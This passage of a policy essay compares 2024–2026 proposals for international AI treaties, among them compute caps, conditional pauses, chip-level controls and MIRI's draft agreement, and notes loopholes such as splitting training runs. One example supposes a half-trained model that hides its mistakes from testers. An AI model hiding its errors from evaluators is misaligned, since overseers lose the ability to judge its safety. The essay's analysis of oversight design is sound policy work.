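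Monitoring is probably easier for AI than it was for smog. Inspectors had to watch thousands of factories and power stations, whereas only a few dozen sites have enough chips for a very large training run. It would become harder if the licensing threshold fell far enough to include ordinary data centres.

ControlAI also expects companies to monitor themselves through oversight committees, review boards and compliance training, as drug and nuclear companies do in the West. The critic says many Chinese companies lack such bodies or find ways around them, and gives the example of the retailer Pinduoduo, which built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Nobody inside the company had enough power to prevent it. An AI company in the same position could keep its declared runs below the threshold, or use chips that the authorities don't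 know about. Chinese developers have also become good at training strong models with little compute, as DeepSeek did with V3.

Miotti should have some sympathy with this criticism, since he and Wasil attacked responsible scaling policies in *Taking control* for letting companies assess themselves. Phase 0 is much better because it puts a powerful regulator over the company's own committees, but the regulator would still depend on their paperwork for most of what it knew. The critic would add records that come from the chips, which requires the help of Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and SMIC, and would also use the Party committees that already sit inside many Chinese technology companies. The Party committees could make a company obey, but they would do so only as long as the Party wanted the treaty to work.

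The last assumption is that countries that sign will continue to want to comply. China still struggles to mass-produce the best chips, so breaking the treaty could cost it access to foreign ones. This reason to comply disappears once China can make enough of its own, and the United States is already in that position. Either country might then quietly support a laboratory outside the rules, and the other would follow. ControlAI addresses defection in Phase 1, but the critic considers this too late because the incentives have to be in place before anyone signs. The critic suggests sanctions and trade restrictions for countries that defect or stay out. Members would get advanced chips with built-in safety controls, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best tested models, and an early promise that any country that builds a safe and very profitable AGI will share some of the gains.

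Miotti would say that this misdescribes the choice. In his view, a country that builds ASI doesn't win anything, because "the only winner is superintelligence", and a government that understood this would have no reason to defect. Rewards help with governments that see AI mainly as a source of money and prestige, so the treaty would need few of them if leaders in both capitals believed him. But a government that agrees with Miotti may still fear that its rival doesn't, and may break the rules to avoid coming second. To reduce that fear, each side needs better evidence of what the other is doing than a national regulator can supply about its own country.

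The critic doesn't conclude that an agreement with China is impossible, and warns that saying so could make it true. American companies and the American government may be the bigger obstacle for now. A strong central government even has an advantage here, since it could settle by order a dispute that might end in a boardroom fight at a Western company.

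## Three designs of 2025: a conditional pause, a limit on running speed, and chips that enforce the cap

*A Narrow Path* and nearly every draft before it would have stopped some AI work as soon as governments adopted them. In November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty in TIME that governments could sign without stopping any work right away. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the parties would halt development only if AI came too close to escaping human control.

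The idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier that year, according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. A company or government makes such a commitment in advance, but has to act on it only if someone finds a particular dangerous capability in an AI system. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Observatory, filled in some of the details after reviewing others' proposals since 2023.

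### Where the earlier proposals agreed

Most of the proposals set a revisable threshold in training compute. They commonly call for checks on any model above it and on the developer's information security and risk management.

The proposed thresholds ran from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) through 10²³ (TAISC) and 10²⁴ (a 2023 scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues) to PauseAI's 10²⁵. The EU and American rules set thresholds at or above the top of this range, as did a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶, which the governor vetoed. The proposals disagree less than their ten-thousandfold range suggests, because the thresholds trigger different restrictions. Developers above Miotti and Wasil's threshold only have to follow regulations, whereas TAISC reserves models above its threshold for a single laboratory.

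The drafters disagreed more seriously about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil would make a company show that its model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti for the opposite approach. He assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and thinks current tests are too weak for that. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but passing doesn't show that a model can, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. He suggests, among other things, a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

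Some researchers doubted that a treaty was feasible, because ratification is slow and the United States and China are rivals. They proposed strengthening existing bodies that deal with AI, such as the G7 and the standards organisations. Others preferred a framework convention, in which states sign general commitments first and negotiate specific ones later, as they did on climate change. Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues chose a treaty because the harms could cross any border. They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining it.

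### A pause with a condition

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no FLOP figure. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide which compute counts towards it and revise it. They could also add other measures. A developer above the threshold could carry on training, subject to three audits:

- Public bodies such as the institutes would test the model at intervals during training, with access to some or all of its internal workings.
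- Accredited private auditors would check the developer's information security, because a thief who stole the model could strip out its safeguards.
- Private auditors would also check how the developer assesses risks and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants, where it reviews documents and interviews employees.

Each audit can catch some risks that the others miss. A model could pass its tests and still do great harm if a criminal group stole it, or if the company tended to ignore warnings from its staff. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can't work without the United States and China.

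The conditional pause proposal uses two different standards for halting training. The institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to act only when an institute determines that it does. Many real cases would fall between these standards. For example, an institute might find that a half-trained model sometimes hides its mistakes, but be unable to tell whether it would do so when the stakes were high. If the treaty required a halt in such cases, it would come close to the ban in *Taking control*, since nobody knows how to show that an advanced model is safe. If it let training continue until someone found proof of danger, the halt might come too late.

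Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests can't yet certify a model as safe, and quote the UK institute's statement to that effect. They argue that governments can start the other two audits now, since other dangerous industries already have them, while research on testing continues. Institutes could also demand a numerical safety case. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. This is a sensible order of work, but the halt, which is the purpose of the treaty, would still depend on testing, the treaty's least developed part.

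The main argument for a conditional treaty is that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an opinion article, cites forecasts that put AGI anywhere from two or three years to a decade away. It argues that a conditional treaty suits all of them because it restricts development only when a serious threat is close. This argument holds only if the institutes notice the threat in time.

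The condition also makes the treaty easier to sign than to keep, because nothing would stop on the day the United States and China joined, and the halt would take effect when one of them had a very powerful model nearly finished. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* made a related point, that dominant countries resist burdens they consider disproportionate, as large polluters have resisted limits on carbon.

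Each country would probably also judge its own companies, because the most thorough tests need secret information and security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national AI safety institutes would have to recognise each other's results. The British and American institutes have already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together, but those countries are allies and the companies volunteered. China has no official institute, although five Chinese institutions together do similar work. An American president would have to accept a Chinese institution's word that a Chinese model was safe, and China's leaders would have to accept the American institute's word about American models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave enforcement to each government.

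The treaty does little about models that already exist. The tests take place during development and the remedy is to pause it, so there is no procedure for withdrawing a finished model. A company with an existing model above the threshold would presumably face the security and governance audits, but nobody could audit the thousands of people who had downloaded an open-weight model.

### Aguirre's two caps

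Existing models matter more in Anthony Aguirre's plan because it would limit running speed as well as training compute. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed hard caps of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running. Its expanded version, *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), raised the caps to 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The new training cap was higher than any model's training compute at the time, and a thousand times Miotti and Wasil's.

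OpenAI's o1 had shown that a finished model can perform better by working longer on each answer, which a training cap doesn't limit. Aguirre worries that enough models, connected in the right way to each other and to other software, could be superhuman even if each was under the training cap. He also thinks speed alone makes a system hard to control, and compares controlling one to being chief executive of a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster.

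The original running cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have held a model like GPT-4 at its release to two or three times the speed of human thought. That model needed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, and Aguirre estimates that keeping up with a person takes around seven tokens a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Aguirre raised the cap on running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s to account for reasoning models such as o1 and its successor o3. He estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of visual puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. Under the old cap, each puzzle would have taken o3 between one and twelve days. Matching a person's speed would have required about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

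The new cap would therefore limit a system that needs as much compute to reason as o3 does to about human speed, but it would let less compute-intensive models run much faster. A model that used as much compute per token as the original GPT-4 could write 25,000 times faster than a person thinks. The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. By Aguirre's figures, a Llama model about as good as GPT-4 can match human speed with roughly a thirteenth of the compute. If reasoning models improved by as much, one as good as o3 could work about 13 times faster than a person without breaking the cap, so the running cap has to fall over time, as a training cap does.

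10²⁰ FLOP/s is equivalent to 100,000 H100s running at full speed on the same problem. A company could still own far more chips and use them to serve millions of separate customers. The cap applies to existing models, including open-weight ones, because it depends on how a model is run, regardless of when it was trained.

### Counting everything behind an answer

Aguirre counts compute by working backwards from an AI system's output. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. This includes the computation used to produce the output, train the model, prepare the data, and train any other model that helped prepare the data.

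Suppose a company trains a large model, has it write a huge collection of worked examples, and trains a smaller model on them:

- training the large model: 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- writing the examples: 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- training the smaller model: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Aguirre's total for the smaller model is 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the cap even though the large model was under it. Developers customarily report only the smaller model's own training run, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines would also count the compute used to generate the examples, but not the large model's training, for a total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

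Dalrymple had also counted parent models, and Aguirre credits him in *Close the Gates*. But Dalrymple's rule could have counted the training of every chatbot whose writing had ended up on the web, so Aguirre stops the count wherever a person "has provided a significant change to the input". If a company trains on an article that a chatbot drafted, the chatbot's training counts against the company unless a journalist rewrote the draft.

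Human judgement also matters when a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the best. If a person chooses among three candidates trained at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, the total is 5 × 10²⁶, because Aguirre leaves out trials that people discard. If a program chooses, the natural reading is that all three count and the total is 1.5 × 10²⁷. This is a strange result, because a company could cut its counted total by two-thirds by having an employee approve the program's choice. It could also have staff lightly edit a chatbot's examples in the hope that a regulator would call the changes significant.

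One version of the cap also limits how long a system can work by itself. In the main text of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre applies the 10²⁷ FLOP cap to all compute that goes into an output, including both training and running the model. A system that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then ran at the maximum allowed speed, building on its own earlier output, would use up the other half in 58 days. After that, a person would have to step in. The strictest tier in the appendixes applies the same cap to training alone, which would let the system run indefinitely. The broader version is better because much of Aguirre's concern is about systems that build on their own results for months with nobody involved.

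Keeping such accounts would be hard, especially for a system that reads the web as it works. Aguirre would at first accept quarterly good-faith estimates from anyone above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Later, he wants a cryptographic certificate of the compute behind every output.

### What the caps would miss

Aguirre concedes that his caps are unlikely to prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low. They are there to stop superintelligence. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at recognising images fell 2.5-fold a year, and says a limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. An international agency could lower the caps in response, but he also relies on rules about what a system can do:

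| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three, Aguirre's definition of AGI | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, and a permanent kill switch |
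| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

The tiers classify some systems oddly. *Keep the Future Human* lists DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Its developer would have to register it and prepare a safety case, while GPT-4, which is strong only in generality, might need neither. The tiers also don't distinguish new models from those already on sale, so a regulator would have to either withdraw popular products or exempt them, as under *A Narrow Path*.

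Licences take time to set up (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law), so Aguirre would begin with liability. The developer of a system that is high on all three scales would owe compensation for any harm it caused, however careful the developer had been, as the owner of a wild animal does. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or by staying under a compute threshold set at most a tenth as high as the caps. He hopes companies will then choose not to build AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

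Liability is a poor defence against a disaster so severe that no courts remain to award damages, and Aguirre agrees that it can't ultimately replace regulation. He would also let judges order a developer to stop before any harm occurs.

Aguirre would have the United States act alone at first. The government would ask companies to stop runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and tell other countries that it might withdraw the request if they didn't follow. Within a year it would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chipmakers to add controls to their hardware. It would negotiate a treaty with China and the other countries that make advanced chips only after these steps. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have banned models first and left inspection for later. Aguirre's order is clearly better because governments would already have a way to check a limit by the time they agreed on it.

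### Controls inside the chip

Many phones will install only approved software, and their owners can lock them remotely after a theft. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, argues that AI chips could have similar features, which would let a "governor" limit what the owner does with them:

- A chip could prove its location. The governor sends it a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.
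- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A chip could perform a fixed amount of work and then stop until the governor renewed its permission.

By default, the company that sells the chips would control whether they run. China would then need an American company's permission to run its data centres, and would surely refuse. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre suggests dividing this power among several parties. If five governments held keys and the chips needed four of them, any two governments could switch the chips off by withholding their keys, but no single government could. This protects each country from a single rival, but two hostile governments could still shut down a third country's chips.

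In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combined controls like these with chip tracking and trade rules. Their proposed "Compute Pause Button" would make training above a threshold practically impossible as well as illegal. They give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a first ceiling but don't commit to a number.

They do have a useful method for lowering the threshold. When a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less compute, regulators would cut the threshold. For instance, if a score that once took 10²⁵ FLOP now took 5 × 10²⁴, they might halve it. As with Dalrymple's board, a company could still hide an improvement.

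| Control | What it does | What exists | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licences | Chips stop after a set amount of work until the owner gets a new licence | Intel can switch on features in some processors after sale | Within a year |
| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together | Slower cables and physical separation of chips | Under a year |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a new model, which won't run elsewhere without a key | Nothing ready for AI chips | One to five years |
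| Tamper-proof FLOP caps | A sealed processor counts the compute and stops the run | A concept | Several years |
| Chip registry and tracking | Record who makes, owns and moves each chip | Similar systems for medicines and some minerals | No estimate |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies verify who rents large amounts of compute | Banks do this, and the US government has proposed it for cloud providers | No estimate |
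| Production quotas | Limit how many advanced chips factories make | Quotas for controlled drugs and oil | No estimate |

Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of these ideas from MIRI's earlier work on verification. Their plan also includes export controls, which several governments already apply to chips. The estimates in the last column date from 2024.

### Quick controls and strong ones

The controls that could be ready soon are the easiest to defeat. Manufacturers could add offline licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs them, but a well-funded attacker could tamper with the update or forge a licence.

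Licences also limit individual chips rather than training runs. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 10²¹ FLOP a month. If every chip had a monthly licence for that amount, 10,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP without renewing their licences. The authority would therefore need to know which chips were working together. An order to pause could also take a month to have its full effect. Shorter licences would make the pause faster but require more paperwork.

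Fixed sets were meant to deal with chips working together. Al Ramiah and colleagues have largely lost confidence in them and would use them only alongside controls on total compute, because DeepMind showed in 2025 that developers can spread training over separate clusters with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they once needed and get similar results.

The most promising control is a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors everything the chip does. Each time the chip passed on part of a calculation, its supervisor would attach a record of the compute used, and the next chip's supervisor would add its own. Anyone checking the finished model could trace these records back to its random initial weights and add up the total compute. This is close to the ledger that Aguirre's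 accounting needs.

Receipts would also make it much harder to cheat by splitting a large run into many small ones. A simple counter on each chip can't detect this, because each piece stays under the limit. But nobody has built flexHEGs at scale, and every party would have to trust that the supervisor had no hidden weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the design so that all sides could examine it.

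Model locking addresses theft and early release. A new model would leave the chips encrypted, and an oversight body would hold the key. The developer could still train, test and use the model internally, so locking would not help if the developer lost control of it. Locking also would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Licences restrict older models clumsily, because a simple counter can't distinguish training a new model from running an old one. A strict quota would therefore limit both, and a hospital might have to wait for permission to use its chips because the authority was worried about someone else's training run.

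Al Ramiah and colleagues claim that credible mechanisms already exist, which is fair for customer checks and export controls but much less so for the chips. They answer that no single control has to be perfect. They propose that governments start with registries and licences while engineers work on stronger hardware. Inspectors could check what the chips can't report, an approach that MIRI's draft treaty takes much further. They point to the American vaccine programme of 2020, which began manufacturing before the trials had finished, though they admit that their proposal lacks the near-universal support the vaccine had.

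Tracking and quotas depend less on new technology. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and a central registry would record its owner, location and declared purpose through every sale. Production quotas would be modeled on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which decides each year how much of a controlled drug manufacturers may make, based on expected legitimate use. For AI chips, someone would have to estimate legitimate demand across nearly every use of AI. A low estimate would raise prices for hospitals and start-ups long before it stopped a company with a billion dollars to spend.

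Quotas also come late, because the chips already in Colossus 2 could pass even Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than three weeks at 40% utilisation. Enforcing a cap would mean updating, retrofitting or replacing the hardware in such sites, and the owners would have little reason to agree unless their competitors had to do the same.

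## The MIRI draft: its thresholds and its rules for existing models

Al Ramiah and colleagues took many of their controls from MIRI, which published two versions of its own treaty in 2025. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared that September on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers who accepted the book's argument wanted to know what governments should do. Members of the US Congress had asked too, according to MIRI's introduction to the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI also warns there that its drafters aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

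Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full agreement in November, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has 15 articles, with notes on the reasoning and on precedents in earlier treaties. The United States and China would run it together, whereas the September version would have set up a world agency. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have had years of success in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

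Both versions set the same compute thresholds, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats them. Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

### A ban that inspectors can apply

Article I commits every party not to develop or deploy ASI and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines ASI as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition. Miotti and Wasil's ban on human-level AI had a similar problem, but Scher and colleagues avoid it with a legal presumption that any developer exceeding the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

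Inspectors would therefore only have to count operations. But the presumption makes no allowance for honest mistakes, so a university that miscounted would be in the same legal position as a secret state project. The treaty permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

Articles II and IV set three thresholds. For each one, the table adds the cost of renting the compute at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices and the time a training run of that size would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

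| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days | Up to $7,000 |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report, approval and approved techniques only | More than 7.3 days | More than $7,000 |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Banned | More than 73 days | More than $70,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years | More than $700,000 |

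For a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer's government would have to send an international technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behaviour.

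The September version was more lenient. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. An overworked agency might therefore let a dangerous run through by default. Under the November rule, overworked inspectors would delay harmless runs, possibly many of them, because 10²² FLOP is only enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Such a run costs $7,000, and two governments would have to send inspectors to approve it.

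The technical body could make exceptions, called carve-outs, for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, while others, between 10²² and 10²⁴, would get a presumption of approval, which would remove much of the burden on researchers. MIRI's exceptions depend on a model's purpose, whereas MAGIC's exemption depended on who was training it. MIRI's approach is safer because nobody gets a general right to build what everyone else has given up. But the list also includes "other activities" that the body's director considers safe, and a government under pressure from its companies would push to widen that category. In September an exception needed a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, but in November it needed only that neither the United States nor China objected.

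### The list of permitted techniques

The November version also added a whitelist of training techniques. Developers could use only the listed methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would check the code. No earlier draft went this far. Dalrymple, Aguirre and others wanted to lower their thresholds when methods improved, which requires someone to notice the improvement, while MIRI would use the whitelist to try to keep better methods out of large runs.

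MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers would probably be able to use methods that existed before the agreement. Use of a newer method would be evidence that somebody had broken the treaty's restrictions on AI research. MIRI wants those restrictions because, if methods improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 chips would then have to fall below two within two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

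MIRI's drafters worry even more about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery that large could weaken the agreement with little warning.

The whitelist is a good idea, but it has two gaps. Inspectors would have to recognise a new technique in code written by people with a reason to disguise it, and they wouldn't look at any run below 10²² FLOP. Researchers could develop and test an improvement below that threshold, in runs of a week or less, and only the research rules would prohibit this.

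### How the draft counts

Under MIRI's rule, inspectors calculate the total both as the number of operations performed and as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and use the higher figure. This avoids the flaw in Miotti and Wasil's rule, which counted only 32-bit operations.

The draft doesn't spell out the conversion, but its measure of chip speed weights operations by their number of bits, which suggests that one 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit ones. Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10²³ operations:

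- with 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit equivalent is 3 × 10²³, so the higher figure is 6 × 10²³, under the cap
- with 16-bit numbers, both figures are 6 × 10²³
- with 32-bit numbers, the 16-bit equivalent is 1.2 × 10²⁴, over the cap

A developer therefore can't reduce its count by using fewer bits. Dalrymple's weights may better reflect how much each operation contributes to training, but negotiators would have to agree on every weight. MIRI's rule needs no weights for operations below 16 bits.

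The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. Such a search involves training many trial versions of a model, so a developer who trained 12 versions with 10²³ FLOP each would apparently be over the cap. The European Commission doesn't count failed experiments, and Aguirre doesn't count discarded trials.

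The definition of training is much weaker on models that help to train other models. When an old model generates training data for a new one, no parameters change, so on a literal reading this isn't training. The old model's own training belongs to an earlier run, so neither computation would count towards the new model's 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Dalrymple and Aguirre would count both. The whitelist could cover part of this gap, because MIRI includes data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and the technical body could refuse to list it. Below 10²² FLOP, developers could still copy freely from a much larger model.

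### Models that already exist

When Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had open weights. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have made it illegal to possess any of them, but didn't explain how to get rid of the copies. The MIRI draft would let people keep using all of them. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded, but can stop them from making large changes to it.

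Article II of the MIRI draft classifies any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, which has the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Without this rule, a company could train an old model on another trillion words and claim that this was still pre-training.

The cap on post-training would allow only minor changes to the largest models but substantial changes to smaller ones. Heim and Koessler thought fine-tuning typically used 1% of training compute. At that rate, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would use 3 × 10²² FLOP, within the cap. Fine-tuning Grok 4 would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50 times the cap.

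The cap would also have stopped DeepSeek's R1, a major 2025 release. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by giving V3 further training. MIRI puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training made up roughly 20% of that, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times the cap.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give compute thresholds. Only MIRI's sets a fixed FLOP limit on post-training. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it uses, so somebody has to judge whether the model has improved. Inspectors could apply MIRI's limit without testing the model, but it would not cover techniques that improve a model using very little compute.

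Its wording leaves some problems for negotiators:

- **Repeated runs.** The cap applies to each post-training run, and nothing in Articles II or IV adds successive runs together. A developer could train an old model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP a hundred times without reporting anything. Counting all the training a model has received since the agreement began would prevent this.
- **Unfinished models.** A company might be halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP when the agreement takes effect. If the unfinished model counts as one created before the agreement, the company can keep it and add 10²³ FLOP. If the run counts as new training, it has to stop, and the draft doesn't settle whether it can keep the model.
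- **A rush to finish.** Developers can use anything they complete before the deadline, so a company that saw the treaty coming would have a strong reason to train the largest model it could.

MIRI's main answer to the last problem is to act early. Article IV limits training but not the use of finished models, so it can't help once there is a model that is dangerous to run. Governments would then have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. They judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building ASI, but this needs rechecking with every new release.

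The draft also doesn't limit how intensively people can use an existing model. Its definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Aguirre meant his limit on running speed to close this gap.

### What 16 chips can do

Article V lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, twice the number Yudkowsky and Soares called clearly safe in their book. In 2025 the chips cost about $500,000, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that private individuals would almost never exceed it, but low enough that an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be worth trying.

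They assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is about twice as fast as at 16-bit, and at 50% utilisation:

- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at full speed
- × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in practice
- 10²² FLOP at that speed takes 7.3 days, 10²³ takes 73 days and 10²⁴ takes two years

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the three runs would take 18 days, six months and five years.

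The explanation of the 16-chip limit gives the time needed to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and concludes that unmonitored chips could reach the reporting threshold but not, in practice, the ban threshold. It leaves out the post-training cap, which somebody with 16 H100s could cross in about ten weeks without owning any chips that the treaty requires them to declare. Article V forbids using unmonitored chips for prohibited training, so this would be illegal, but no inspector would be present to detect it.

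Lowering the chip limit wouldn't fix this. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would lengthen the ten weeks to about five months. The limit would have to be 1.6 chips for the post-training cap to take as long to reach as the main one, and they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

It's not clear how much harm would follow. Repeating R1's post-training on 16 chips would take about 19 months. Memory is also a constraint, since 16 H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes and V3's parameters would fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, leaving the rest for all the other data that training needs. An evader would probably choose a smaller open model. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added the same 1,280 gigabytes to the definition of a monitored cluster, to hinder secret training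 across many small sites.

But the gap would widen with time. If post-training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 10²³ FLOP would achieve slightly more than the 8 × 10²³ FLOP DeepSeek used to post-train R1. The post-training cap therefore depends more than the other thresholds on the research restrictions and on people reporting violations.

### Why the cap is below the models of 2025

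The largest known training run used about 500 times MIRI's cap. Scher and colleagues prefer to compare the cap with DeepSeek-V3, which used three times as much compute as the cap allows and which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI also mentions R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These models are fair examples of what a developer can achieve with a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, but they are among the strong models that used the least compute, so the comparison makes the cap look less restrictive than it would be for OpenAI or xAI.

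MIRI argues for a threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train ASI, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's loss but not the abilities that come with it, and they hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if the agreement froze both, so the parties might be able to set a better threshold some years into the halt than at the start.

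MIRI admits that its thresholds are a gamble. It assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to build artificial superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that training runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor, aren't enough even with any methods discovered illegally afterwards.

MIRI also thinks current models may already be close to danger. By the time it wrote, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models substantially helping novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. There were anecdotes of AI significantly speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI likens the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

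MIRI concedes that a cap set too low would waste a great deal of value, but its rule for existing models makes the loss much smaller than it sounds. People would keep every model they already had and give up only the better ones that would have followed, whereas Miotti and Wasil's cap of the same size would have taken away GPT-4. The arms treaties that MIRI cites as precedents required more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each.

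MIRI's strongest reason for setting the cap so low is delay. It imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, while training methods kept improving. If they improved threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run at the cap would match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods available at publication after one year, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and 9 × 10²⁴ after two. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would match 10²⁵ and then 10²⁶. A cap that was below the frontier at publication could therefore allow new models as good as the best of 2025 by the time any government signed. MIRI later estimated even faster algorithmic progress but left the numbers unchanged in May 2026.

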